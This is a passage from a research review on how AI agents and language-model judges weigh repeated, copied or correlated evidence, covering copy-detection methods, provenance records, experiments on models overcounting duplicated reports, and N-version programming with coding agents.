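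| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

Only source 1 is right about everyone. Sources 4 and 5 copied from source 3, so a majority vote gives the wrong answers for DeWitt, Carey and Halevy.

The method compares how likely each match would be with and without copying. Suppose each source is wrong 20 percent of the time, every item has 100 possible false values, and a copier takes 80 percent of its values from the original. Two independent sources would then give the same false value for only 0.04 percent of items (0.2 × 0.2 / 100). If one copies the other, they do so for about 16 percent. A shared false value therefore multiplies the odds of copying by about 400, while a shared true value multiplies them by only 1.2 and a disagreement divides them by 5:

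odds of copying = starting odds × 1.2ᵗ × 400ᶠ × 0.2ᵈ

Here t is the number of shared true values, f the number of shared false values and d the number of disagreements. For example, suppose 20 percent of pairs involve copying, and two sources agree on ten true values and disagree on two others. The probability of copying is then 6 percent. If they also share one false value, it rises to 96 percent.

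This calculation requires knowing which values are false, which is what the system is meant to determine. Dong and colleagues therefore alternate between estimating which sources copy and updating the list of true values with a vote that gives likely copies less weight.

In the example, the probability of copying between sources 1 and 2 starts at 87 percent because they give the same values for three researchers. It falls to 18 percent once the method identifies those values as true, while the probabilities among sources 3, 4 and 5 stay at 97 percent or higher. The method then gets four of the five researchers right, and all five if it also weights sources by their estimated accuracy.

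A source suspected of copying still gets part of a vote, since it may have checked some values or found them independently. Suppose three sources give the same answer, each pair has a 40 percent chance of involving copying, and copiers take 80 percent of their values from the original. The first source gets a full vote, the second gets 0.68 (1 − 0.4 × 0.8), and the third gets 0.46 (0.68²).

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015) explain in *Data Fusion* that accuracy can also help identify which of two sources copied the other. If the shared values are much more or less accurate than one source's data as a whole, that source is more likely to be the copier.

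The 2009 paper also tested the method on 877 online bookstores, which often listed different authors for the same book. The researchers checked the results against the covers of 100 books.

| Method | Correct author lists |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71% |
| Weighting by accuracy, ignoring copying | 79% |
| Discounting copies, ignoring differences in accuracy | 83% |
| Discounting copies and weighting by accuracy | 87% |
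| The same, with partial credit for similar lists | 89% |

Being copied often was not a sign of quality, since a vote among only the ten stores that others appeared to copy most was right 58 percent of the time.

For AI agents, the main difficulty is that some wrong answers are more common than others. On one of the leaderboards that Kim and colleagues analysed, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time. If independent sources gave the same wrong answer that often, a shared mistake would multiply the odds of copying by about 7, not 400. A method that didn't account for this would misclassify common errors as copying. Dong and colleagues describe an extension for false values that are not equally likely, but a developer would have to know which errors are common to use it.

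The method also needs many answers from each pair of sources. Dong and colleagues looked for copying only between bookstores that had at least ten books in common, but when agents answer one question, each pair of agents provides only one comparison. A developer could compare the agents' answers to past questions, which may show that they share a model or a search index, but not whether two agents read the same page this time.

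Dishonest sources can avoid detection by copying less. Dong and colleagues simulated a group that tried to replace one true value with a false one, against 25 other sources. Even a group of 1,000 failed when its members copied all their other values from one source, but a group of six succeeded when its members copied only half and chose the rest at random.

### How reliable provenance records are

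A record of what each agent read can replace some of this inference. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on tracing how agents reach their answers. A detailed record covers search queries, retrieved documents, tool outputs, items from memory and messages from other agents, and how these are connected.

The survey distinguishes evidence that supports an answer from information that influenced it. For example, a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it. Both matter for independence. If two agents read the same faulty article, both may repeat its error even if only one cites it, so a list of citations is not enough to establish that their answers are independent.

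Even a complete list of roots does not show how strongly errors are correlated, which is why Bara's simpler provenance-aware formula was still overconfident.

Records can also lose information as agents pass them on. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, sent claims through chains of five agents. Each agent received a claim with its source, evidence, support status and history, and had to return all of these with its summary.

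When all five agents ran on the same model, they returned between 84 and 94 percent of the records complete at each stage. In a chain of five different models, four returned more than 99 percent complete, but Mistral 7B returned only 64.6 percent. Cao and Dou checked each stage separately, so losses at different stages can add up. If the failures were unrelated, only about 60 percent of the records in the same-model chains would have remained complete through all five stages.

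These were small open models, and larger ones may be more reliable. A developer can avoid the problem by having software log each source when an agent opens it, so that no model has to copy the record. Passing on the record did help preserve the claims themselves. In the same-model chains, 97 percent of claims kept their original meaning after five stages, compared with 63 percent when agents passed on only text.

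Asking a model afterwards which passages it used is less reliable. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, had models list the sentences that supported an answer, then asked the same question again with only those sentences as the source. This reproduced the original answer in 65 percent of cases for GPT-4o mini, 74 percent for GPT-4o and 53 percent for Gemini 2 Flash. These are older models, so current ones may do better.

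Lin and colleagues' alternative method searches for a small set of sentences that reproduces the answer, and costs about as much as the original query. Finding such a set shows that the answer can be derived from those sentences, but not that the model originally used them. The document may contain the same fact twice, and a model that learned the answer in training may return it regardless of which passage it receives.

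A model can also try to trace cited pages to their original sources. Zhao and colleagues instruct a model to group pages by this "evidence root". A page that only summarises reports from several outlets does not count as a separate root. This approach depends on pages stating where their information came from, which a rewritten press release may not do.

Records also cover only the kinds of connection a developer has chosen to track. Raja's system treated two physics textbooks as fully separate because they had different authors, publishers and websites. If both authors had learned the same mistaken explanation as students, the system's checks would not have revealed this.

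Participants may also falsify their records to appear independent. Protection against tampering would help, but Wang and colleagues found it reported for few of the systems they reviewed. Bara suggests that participants could use cryptography to prove that they share no sources without revealing what their sources are. A journalist, for instance, might then be able to show that two reports came from different informants while keeping both anonymous.

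An accurate record can still mislead a system if someone plants the same false claim in two places. Metales and colleagues simulated pairs of sources that agreed on a false claim without copying from each other. A rule that required two separate sources accepted all of these claims.

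## Experiments with language models as judges of repeated evidence

Bara combined reports with formulas, so he knew how much weight each one carried. Many systems instead put all the reports into one prompt and ask a language model for a verdict. Developers of these systems don't set the weight of a second report from the same source, so researchers have to infer it from how the model's answers change.

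### Evidence with a known value

Shao and colleagues tested language models on 2,976 cases from the setup they used to compare count-once rules. Each case has a hidden state, either 0 or 1, and two sources that give three reports each. The model must give the probability that the state is 1, which is 25, 50 or 75 percent before any reports arrive. Each source takes a reading of the state, and each of its three reports contains that reading, sometimes with an error.

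Each report is again right 65 percent of the time. The cases differ in where the errors arise, which determines ρ between reports from the same source. There are 744 cases at each of four levels of ρ.

| ρ | Source reads the state correctly | Report misstates the reading | Value of three agreeing reports, in independent reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 35% | 3 |
| 0.3 | 74.9% | 19.9% | 1.702 |
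| 0.6 | 68.8% | 10.1% | 1.274 |
| 1 | 65% | 0% | 1 |

The last column follows from the two before it. At ρ = 0.3, if all three reports from a source say 1, the odds that the state is 1 rise by a factor of

(0.749 × 0.801³ + 0.251 × 0.199³) / (0.251 × 0.801³ + 0.749 × 0.199³) ≈ 2.87

In both the numerator and the denominator, the first term covers the case where all three reports pass on the reading correctly, and the second covers the case where all three misstate it. A single report raises the odds by a factor of 0.65/0.35, or 1.86. Since log(2.87)/log(1.86) is about 1.70, the three reports provide as much evidence as 1.70 independent reports. The second report adds the equivalent of 0.53 independent reports, and the third adds only 0.18.

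If 0 and 1 were equally likely at the start and this source were the only one, the correct probability would be 74 percent. Treating all three reports as independent would give 86 percent, and counting the source once would give 65 percent.

The first-child rule, which keeps only each source's earliest report, adds the most error at ρ = 0, where counting every report gives the correct probability. Because the evidence is limited, even the correct probability has a mean squared error of 0.133 against the true state, and the rule increases this error by a third.

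### Models that obeyed and became less accurate

Shao and colleagues tested the first-child rule as an instruction by giving four commercial models each case with and without a sentence telling them to use only a source's earliest report and count it once. Both versions of the prompt included all six reports, the source of each report, the error rates and the value of ρ. An answer counted as following the rule if it was within 0.001 of the rule's result. The table gives the results at ρ = 0. Error is the average squared difference from the correct probability.

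| Model | Obedient answers, out of 744 | Error without the instruction | Error with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 744 | Below 0.0001 | 0.0441 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 744 | Below 0.0001 | 0.0441 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 727 | 0.0139 | 0.0434 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 165 | 0.0789 | 0.0648 |

Without the instruction, Opus and Sol gave the correct probability in all but one of their 1,488 answers. With it, they followed the rule exactly, so their answers had the full error that the rule produces. For example, if all six reports are 1 and the two states were equally likely at the start, the correct probability at ρ = 0 is 97.6 percent, but a model that uses one report per source will answer 77.5 percent.

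Luna improved without following the rule. Its answers matched the rule's result 165 times, and in 164 of those cases the result was the starting probability, as happens when the two earliest reports contradict each other. In the 415 cases where the rule gave a result other than the starting probability, Luna's answer matched it once.

The model's main fault was repeating the starting probability instead of updating it on the evidence. Across all levels of ρ, it did this in 53 percent of its answers without the instruction and 43 percent with it. The improvement was statistically clear only at ρ = 0.

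Haiku obeyed most of the time at every level, but the effect on its accuracy reversed as ρ rose.

| ρ | Correct value of three agreeing reports | Haiku's weight for them | Error without the instruction | Error with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3.9 | 0.0139 | 0.0434 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 0.0185 | 0.0251 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 0.0221 | 0.0126 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.9 | 0.0312 | 0.0010 |

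Haiku gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level of ρ. At ρ = 1, it counted three reports of a single reading almost as three independent ones, so the instruction removed nearly all of its error. At ρ = 0, it overcounted only slightly, and the instruction made it undercount by a larger amount.

Two open models overcounted even more. At ρ = 1, Qwen2.5-32B gave three agreeing reports the weight of 3.4 independent ones, and Gemma 3 27B gave them the weight of 5.5. The instruction reduced their errors at ρ = 1 by 0.078 and 0.043, respectively, although their answers rarely matched the rule's result.

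Some of the gap between how well the strong and weak models counted may come from how much working they could do. Opus and Sol had a reasoning phase before they answered, while Haiku and Luna did not. In a later run, the researchers told Haiku not to show any working. Its average response shrank from 189 tokens (word fragments) to 15, and the number of correct probabilities fell from 375 to 75 out of 998.

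A milder note was safer than the count-once instruction. It said that copies add nothing, that the value of other reports from one source depends on how they arose, and that the model should avoid counting too much or too little. The note never raised a commercial model's error by more than 0.0002. But it reduced the error of Haiku, the model that most needed correction, by only 0.0027 at ρ = 1, compared with 0.0302 for the count-once instruction. Listing the reports under their sources changed the average error by less than 0.002 at every level.

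All of these results depend on numbers that a real system rarely has. When the researchers gave the models these numbers, both matched the full-information answer in all 998 cases. When they described the dependence in words and withheld the error rates, Opus matched it in 319 cases and Sol in 435. Some drop was inevitable because the models lacked the information for an exact answer. Opus still gave three agreeing reports a weight of 1.86 at ρ = 0.3, close to the correct 1.70.

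A developer can find out whether an instruction helps without knowing ρ. If b is the correct probability and q is the model's answer, the expected squared difference between q and the outcome is

b(1 − b) + (q − b)²

The first part is the same with and without the instruction, so it cancels when the developer compares the two on questions with known answers. The difference estimates how far the instruction moves the model toward or away from the correct probability.

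### Recognising a shared trial but counting it twice

Shao and colleagues labelled the source of every report, but a reader of medical research often has to notice that two papers describe the same trial and then decide how that affects the evidence. Krishna and colleagues tested these two steps separately. GPT-5.5 identified the shared origin of two papers on the STRIVE migraine trial but still counted them as independent.

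The same thing happened with drugs for asthma and kidney disease. Across the three topics, GPT-5.5 picked the paper from the separate trial in all 30 recognition calls. In the 15 calls where it had to weigh the evidence, it marked the second paper from the first trial as independent corroboration every time. It did not make this mistake in any of the 45 control calls, which included exact repeats of a paper, so the error was specific to a new paper with a new title that reported on the same patients.

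The researchers then tried a remedy on two more topics, early treatment for HIV and a drug combination for lung cancer. They showed the models study identifiers and told them to group papers by trial before judging the evidence. The table shows in how many of five calls the models treated the second paper from the same trial as independent.

| Model | HIV, before and after grouping | Lung cancer, before and after grouping |
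|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4, then 0 | 4, then 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5, then 5 | 5, then 5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5, then 5 | 5, then 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0, then 0 | 5, then no valid answers |
| Ministral 3 8B | No valid answers | 5, then 0 |

Grouping did not make GPT-5.5 dismiss real corroboration. It still credited the paper from a separate trial in all five calls on each topic.

The gap between recognition and use may partly be due to how the prompts defined independence. The recognition and grouping prompts explained that a follow-up paper on the same study is not independent, but the ordinary prompt for weighing evidence did not. GPT-5.5 may therefore have taken "independent corroboration" to mean any further paper that supports the claim.

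Two other results fit that reading. When the researchers stated the general rule in the kidney disease case, GPT-5.5 stopped crediting the second paper in all five calls. It also made no errors in 20 calls about treatments for septic shock, with the rule again in the prompt. But Qwen3-4B kept crediting the second paper in the kidney disease case even after the researchers told it that both papers came from one trial.

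The outcome is also a label, and a wrong label does not necessarily change the verdict. If one good trial already shows that a drug works, the claim is supported whether the model counts one trial or two. The error would matter more if a system used the label to check a route requirement, because it would then count two papers from one trial as two routes.

Definitions cannot explain every case in which a model recognises something but fails to act on it. Kawada and Kellis asked models to check a proposed answer and, separately, to solve the problem with that answer in view. On logic problems, models that had correctly rejected a wrong answer in the checking task still adopted it 93 to 100 percent of the time when solving the problem.

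### What repetition does to a model's answer

In these medical cases, the second paper at least contained new analysis. Copies of a news report contain nothing new, so a judge that counted evidence correctly would treat three copies like one report. Metales and colleagues tested this with 80 false claims about invented people, about whom the judges had no other information. The judges accepted true claims about these people at nearly the same rate as false ones. The table shows the percentage of false claims that each judge accepted as true.

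| What the judge read | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6 | 21 | 93 | 64 |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0 | 62 | 100 | 61 |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71 | 90 | 100 | 76 |
| Three wordings from three outlets | 34 | 97 | 100 | 100 |

The two small models, Llama and phi4, treated copies as strong confirmation when different outlets carried them. Llama ignored copies from a single outlet, while phi4 gave them some weight. Gemini Flash accepted almost any claim after reading it once, which left no room to measure the effect of copies. For Gemini Pro, the rise from 64 to 76 percent was within chance variation, but it accepted the claim every time it was given three different wordings. It appears to rely on differences in wording, which are a weak sign of independence.

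In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) separated the number of sources from the number of times a text appears. They gave 13 open models conflicting tables of facts about fictional people, places and products, and recorded the probability each model assigned to each version. When each side had one table, most models preferred a government agency to a social media user. The researchers then strengthened the social media side in three ways.

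| Change to the social media side | Average shift in preference, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A second user, named above the same table | 6.2 |
| A second user, with the table printed again | 33.9 |
| The same user, with the table printed again | 30.0 |

Repeating the text without adding a source (third row) had about five times the effect of adding a source without repeating the text (first row). Every model switched to the version from social media in both conditions that printed the table twice.

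Reworded copies of one document can also persuade a model. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) introduces GroupQA, a dataset of 1,635 debatable yes-or-no questions and about 15,000 web documents. On a sample of 200 questions, Naphade gave four models documents that opposed their initial answer. The models changed their answers on 63 to 68 percent of the questions when given different documents, and on 70 to 77 percent when given paraphrases of a single document.

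With only one or two documents in the prompt, different documents were more persuasive than paraphrases, but with more documents, paraphrases were more persuasive. A single document involves no repetition, so any difference at that point must come from the texts themselves or from chance. An AI model wrote the paraphrases, and its prose may affect a reader differently from a paragraph taken from a web page.

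The number of available documents may also have affected the result. The average question has fewer than five documents on each side, but the test allowed up to ten. If there were more paraphrases than original documents, the models had more chances to change their answers. The result clearly shows that paraphrases of one document can change a model's answer, but it is weaker evidence that they are more persuasive than an equal number of separate sources.

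Kawada and Kellis describe how a model updates its answer with a simple equation. The log-odds of a proposed answer after a message are

w × (log-odds before the message) + s

where s is the push from the message and w is the weight the model gives to its own earlier view. Under Bayes' rule, w would be 1. In nine models working on arithmetic problems, it was between 0.20 and 0.65, so the models gave their earlier view too little weight. The researchers also found that two messages in sequence moved a model by less than the sum of their separate effects.

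The equation suggests one reason for this. Suppose w is 0.4, s is 2, and the model starts at even odds. The first message raises the log-odds to 2, or a probability of 88 percent. Applying the same rule to a second message gives 0.4 × 2 + 2 = 2.8, or 94 percent. The correct probability is 88 percent if the second message is a copy and 98 percent if the two messages are independent. The same rule can therefore lead a model to overcount copies and undercount independent reports.

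### Warnings, training and removing copies

Developers can tell the model about the copies, train it to ignore them, or remove them before it reads anything. Metales and colleagues tried the first by adding a note saying that the reports were reprints of one news-agency story and counted as one source. With three copies, acceptance hardly changed for Llama (74 percent) or phi4 (82 percent). It fell to 79 percent for Gemini Flash and to zero for Gemini Pro.

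An acceptance rate of zero is arguably too low, because Gemini Pro accepted 64 percent of the claims after reading a single report, and three copies of a report provide the same evidence as one. The note seems to have made the model discount the report itself, not only the extra copies.

The effect was less extreme when the judge could answer "unsure". Gemini Pro then gave that answer for 89 percent of the claims after one report, and for all of them after three copies with the note. When it could only choose between true and false, it had rejected claims it was unsure about.

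Gemini Pro also responded to a table that replaced the note and listed the same original story for all three reports, with no advice on how to use it. The model then accepted 1 percent of the claims. Reworded copies misled it more often. It accepted 36 percent of the claims even with a note that all three reports were rewrites of one story.

Schuster and colleagues told their models to consider the credibility of each source and not to let simple repetition influence their choice. This instruction weakened the effect of repetition, but in most cases it did not restore the original preference for the government agency.

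Training worked better. The researchers trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same probabilities with a repeated table as the original model gave without the repetition. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this cut the effect of repetition by 78 percent when a government agency and a social media user disagreed, even though neither type of source had appeared in training. It is unclear whether the result would hold for ordinary documents, where repeated text is rarely identical.

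Removing copies helped the small judges that ignored the note. Metales and colleagues inserted false claims into 15,084 real news articles, used software to group likely copies, and showed the judge one article from each group.

| Judge | All articles shown | One per group: exact copies | One per group: rewrites | One per group: rewrites with invented details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi4 | 57–67% | 9% | 14% | 34% |
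| Llama 3.2 3B | 56–62% | 7% | 9% | 25% |

The figures are the percentages of false claims that each judge accepted. The percentage of true claims accepted also fell, by 2.4 points for phi4 and 10 for Llama. Some true claims presumably lost support when the software removed articles that repeated them.

### The same mistake in people

People also count repeated information twice. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked participants to estimate an unknown number from four messages. One message was a noisy signal. Each of the other three was the average of that signal and a new one, so all four messages contained the first signal. A participant who averaged the messages would give the first signal a weight of 62.5 percent, although each of the four signals should have had a weight of 25 percent. Many participants made this mistake, but others corrected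 for the overlap. Most had the mathematical skills to correct for it, and their estimates improved considerably when the researchers drew their attention to the underlying signals. Similarly, stating the rule was enough to correct GPT-5.5's error with the medical trials.

### Why the experiments disagree

The sharpest contrast is between two OpenAI models, GPT-6.1 Sol, which weighted overlapping reports almost perfectly, and GPT-5.5, which counted one trial twice in every call on the first three medical topics. Sol is newer, but the tasks also differed. Sol had a full description of how the reports arose and only had to calculate, whereas GPT-5.5 had to recognize without being told that the shared trial mattered. GPT-5.5 stopped making the error once the prompt included the rule. The two results would be consistent if strong models can handle dependence when it is pointed out but often miss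 it otherwise.

Results for Llama 3.2 3B also conflict. Schuster and colleagues found that 13 models, including this one, favoured a repeated table even when both copies came from the same user. But Metales and colleagues found that a compressed version of the model gave no extra credit to three copies from one outlet.

The experiments measured belief differently, which may explain this. Schuster and colleagues made models choose between two rival facts and recorded small changes in probability. Metales and colleagues recorded only whether the judge accepted a claim, so a small increase in belief could leave the answer unchanged. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

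The studies also differ on whether opposing evidence reduces the effect of repetition. Naphade found that paraphrases had less influence when the prompt already contained one document on each side. In that case, Llama 3.1 70B responded more to different documents than to paraphrases, although some smaller models did not. But in Schuster and colleagues' experiment, repetition changed the preferred answer even though a government agency contradicted the repeated claim.

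The subject matter may account for the difference. Naphade asked about public controversies, which models have views on from training. Schuster and colleagues asked about fictional facts, so their models had no earlier beliefs about them. Obscure subjects resemble fictional facts more than public controversies, which suggests that repetition could mislead models most on topics they know little about.

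The effect of a warning depends on the model and on how specific the warning is. Schuster and colleagues found that a general caution about repetition was rarely enough for open models that had to answer without reasoning. Gemini Pro and GPT-5.5 responded strongly when the researchers identified the shared source or stated the rule for handling it. Even specific warnings had little effect on models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, except for Ministral in the lung cancer case.

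A model that follows a warning closely will also follow a bad one, as Opus and Sol did when the reports were independent. In these experiments, only Shao and colleagues could detect this harm, because they knew the correct probability for partly dependent reports. In the tests with exact copies, the copies added no evidence, so a warning could hardly seem too strict unless it pushed belief below the level for a single report.

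## Tests of combining documents, calculation, code and separate searches

A developer can change an agent's prompt, model, method or documents in the hope that it will make different mistakes from the other agents. Software engineers had the same hope for N-version programming, long before language models existed. In this method, several people separately write a program for the same task, each program receives the same input, and the system uses the majority's output. With only two programs, the system can switch to a safe default when they disagree. Sweden's state railway used such a pair around Gothenburg, and signals turned red when the programs gave different results.

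### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Knight and Leveson (1986) ran the best-known test of whether such programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program for an imaginary anti-missile system to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately from the same specification, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. They then ran all the programs on a million further tests and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly checked reference program.

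Six programs never failed, and the average program failed 702 times. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. Three or more failed together on 704 tests, compared with fewer than one expected under the same assumption.

The shared faults came from similar errors in reasoning. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero degrees, and forgot to check for 180 degrees. The programmers came from two universities, but every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both.

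Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. They tested a single small application, and supporters of the technique criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. But the supporters' assumption that programs fail independently is also hard to confirm. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish independence for extremely reliable software. For example, if two programs each fail once in ten million runs and their failures are independent, they should fail together once in 100 trillion runs, far more than anyone could test.

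In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents that can write, run and correct code. They used the original specification with 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 initial tests.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
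| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per million tests | 702 | 387 |
| Tests on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | 126 | 115 |

The agents' programs were better on average, but they failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Twenty-one programs failed at least once, and of the 210 pairs among them, 121 failed on exactly the same tests. This was true of 55 percent of pairs from different agent systems and 65 percent of pairs from the same system. Changing the programming language made a similarly small difference.

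Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. The program has to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 8, a program with this mistake reports that the points do not fit.

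Voting still helped on average. Ron and colleagues evaluated all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one program that had failed 10,469 times. The other 47 averaged 173 failures.

Voting requires three programs instead of one, and it could not beat the best single programs, because 27 programs never failed. But a developer who had run only the 200 initial tests would not have known which programs those were. A program picked at random had a 56 percent chance of never failing, compared with 68 percent for a random group of three.

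### Changing the prompt, the language or the model

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured which kinds of variety make programs fail on different inputs. Twelve models solved 224 programming problems in five languages with three styles of prompt: a plain instruction, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and a request for an unconventional solution.

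Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. This was 44 percent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently, which implies that independent programs would have reached about 0.95. The next table shows how that percentage changed when all five programs shared one feature.

| Feature | All five the same | At least two different |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt style | 42% | 44% |
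| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Model | 24% | 44% |

Varying the prompt made almost no difference if the group already contained different models. Using several models helped much more, but achieved less than half of the possible gain. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, where a second opinion would be most useful.

The researchers compared a vote among five programs with the average single program, so the result does not show whether a vote would beat the best model. They also removed the 41 percent of programs that failed basic tests, and chose problems that were neither very easy nor very hard for the models. The gain from voting could be larger or smaller on an ordinary mix of programming tasks.

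### Solving one maths problem in several ways

MathPrompter (2023), an early use of separate methods with a language model, solves a maths problem with algebra and with Python code, then compares the results. If they agree, an error in the algebra or the code is less likely. But if the same model reads the problem for both methods, a misreading can still produce two matching wrong answers.

Reasoning and code can also be parts of one route. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025) includes a prompt that instructs a model to explain its reasoning in words and run Python within the same solution. Python can prevent arithmetic errors, but the combined solution produces only one answer, so there is no agreement between routes to check.

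*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) tested whether different reasoning strategies improve a vote. The test used the third AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize, a competition with 50 problems, a five-hour limit and one graphics processor. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b made up to eight attempts at each problem, stopping early if four agreed. Each attempt could run Python, and the final vote gave more weight to confident attempts.

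The standard prompt told the model to explore, plan and verify its solution step by step. Nitarach wrote three alternatives:

- **Small cases first:** work out the answer for 1, 2, 3 and so on, find a pattern, and prove it.
- **Work backwards:** list the conditions the answer must meet, and narrow down the possibilities.
- **Classify, then solve:** identify the type of problem and apply a standard technique for it.

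A fourth alternative told the model to start with code. All configurations had the same number of attempts and the same time limit.

| Prompts for the eight attempts | Problems solved, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| All standard | 39.3 (average of 21 runs) |
| Five standard, one of each of the three alternatives | 40 |
| Three standard, five alternatives | 40 |
| Two of each | 38 |
| All small cases | 37 |
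| All work backwards | 39 |
| All classify | 36 |
| All code first | 41, 38 and 34 (three runs) |

The figures don't support Nitarach's conclusion that more variety made the results steadily worse. The three mixtures averaged 39.3, the same as the standard prompt. Scores with the standard prompt ranged from 34 to 42, with a standard deviation of 1.7, and Nitarach ran each mixture only once. The mixtures showed no measurable benefit, but the tests could have missed an effect of one or two problems in either direction.

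One plausible explanation Nitarach gives is that random sampling already makes the attempts differ, so different prompts add little. To test this, Nitarach reduced the randomness, which should have left more room for the prompts to help. The equal mixture then solved 36 problems, compared with 38 for the standard prompt. Again, these are single runs, so the difference could be chance.

The other explanation is that the attempts' errors were already uncorrelated. Nitarach estimated the error correlation separately for each problem, using the number of correct attempts v out of N:

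ρ = [v(v − 1)/(N(N − 1)) − p²] / [p(1 − p)], where p = v/N

This formula cannot detect a correlation, because it simplifies to −1/(N − 1) for any number of correct attempts between 1 and N − 1. With eight attempts, it gives −0.14 whether two or six are correct. The negative values that Nitarach reports for 19 cases therefore reflect only the number of attempts. The correlation that matters for a vote can be measured only across problems, as in Fortuna and Bertalanič's formula.

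The choice of model had a much larger effect. The smaller gpt-oss-20b solved an average of 31 problems over three runs, about eight fewer than gpt-oss-120b with the same number of attempts. Giving the smaller model 32 attempts lowered its score to 26, which Nitarach attributes to each attempt having less time.

Voting may also have missed correct answers that the model had found. The competition's hosts found that 20 attempts by gpt-oss-120b included at least one correct answer on about 45.5 of the 50 problems, about six more than voting solved on average. Some of this gap arises because the votes used eight attempts instead of 20. Nitarach suggests that a separate check, such as substituting each proposed answer back into the problem, could recover some of the rest, but did not test this.

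Every prompt in this experiment gave the same model the same problem statement. This is less of a limitation for competition maths, where the statement contains all the necessary information, than for questions about the world, where a correct method can still produce a wrong answer from wrong data.

### A record and a calculation with the same wrong input

Suppose a user asks how much carbon dioxide a coal power station emitted last year. One agent finds 2 million tonnes in the station's official emissions record. Another finds in the fuel log that the station burned 800,000 tonnes of coal, multiplies this by 2.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of coal, and also gets 2 million. A third does the same calculation in Python and confirms the result.

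However, the scale that weighs the coal reads 25 percent too high. The station really burned 640,000 tonnes and emitted 1.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Its staff used the scale's readings for both the fuel log and the official record, so all three agents are wrong.

Suppose such scales are accurate 90 percent of the time, and each agent also has a 5 percent chance of making its own mistake. Assume that these mistakes are independent and never produce matching answers.

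| Evidence | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|
| One agent | 85.5% |
| The record and the calculation agree | 90% |
| The record, the calculation and the Python program agree | 90% |

The first calculation is useful because it rules out a misreading of the record. The Python program adds nothing in this model, because the first two agents have already excluded individual mistakes. The remaining 10 percent chance of error comes from the scale.

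The coal supplier's invoices would provide a separate check on the weight, but a calculation based on them would still depend on the figure of 2.5 tonnes. A sensor in the chimney that measures carbon dioxide directly would depend on neither the weight nor that figure. If it also measured about 2 million tonnes, the answer could be wrong only if the scale and the sensor were both off by about the same amount.

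A route requirement would accept the wrong answer if the provenance record stopped at the emissions record and the fuel log instead of going back to the scale.

### Evidence from different knowledge sources

In *Contradiction to Consensus*, Biswas and Uzuner (2026) changed the evidence instead of the prompt. Their system checks claims against sentences from Wikipedia, PubMed (a database of medical research) and Google search results. It searches for both the claim and its negation to avoid finding only supporting evidence. For example, it would search for both "A deficiency of vitamin B12 increases homocysteine" and "A surplus of vitamin B12 decreases homocysteine".

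They tested five models on four sets of claims: SciFact (biomedical claims), PubHealth (health claims), AVeriTeC (disputed social and political claims) and LIAR (political statements). Each model judged the claims with evidence from one source at a time, then with evidence from all three merged into one prompt. The table gives average accuracy across the five models, using results from the same two-way search throughout.

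| Claims | Best single source | Its accuracy | Accuracy with merged evidence | Models that did better with merged evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | PubMed | 60.2% | 60.3% | 2 of 5 |
| PubHealth | Google | 50.1% | 50.3% | 2 of 5 |
| AVeriTeC | Google | 43.0% | 47.6% | 4 of 5 |
| LIAR | Google | 39.8% | 29.8% | 0 of 5 |

Biswas and Uzuner write that merging typically improves on any single source, but it did so in only 8 of the 20 cases. Their comparison for SciFact gives merging an advantage, because the single-source results come from searches for the original claim alone. Merging beat the weaker sources in nearly every case, which would help a developer who didn't know which source was best.

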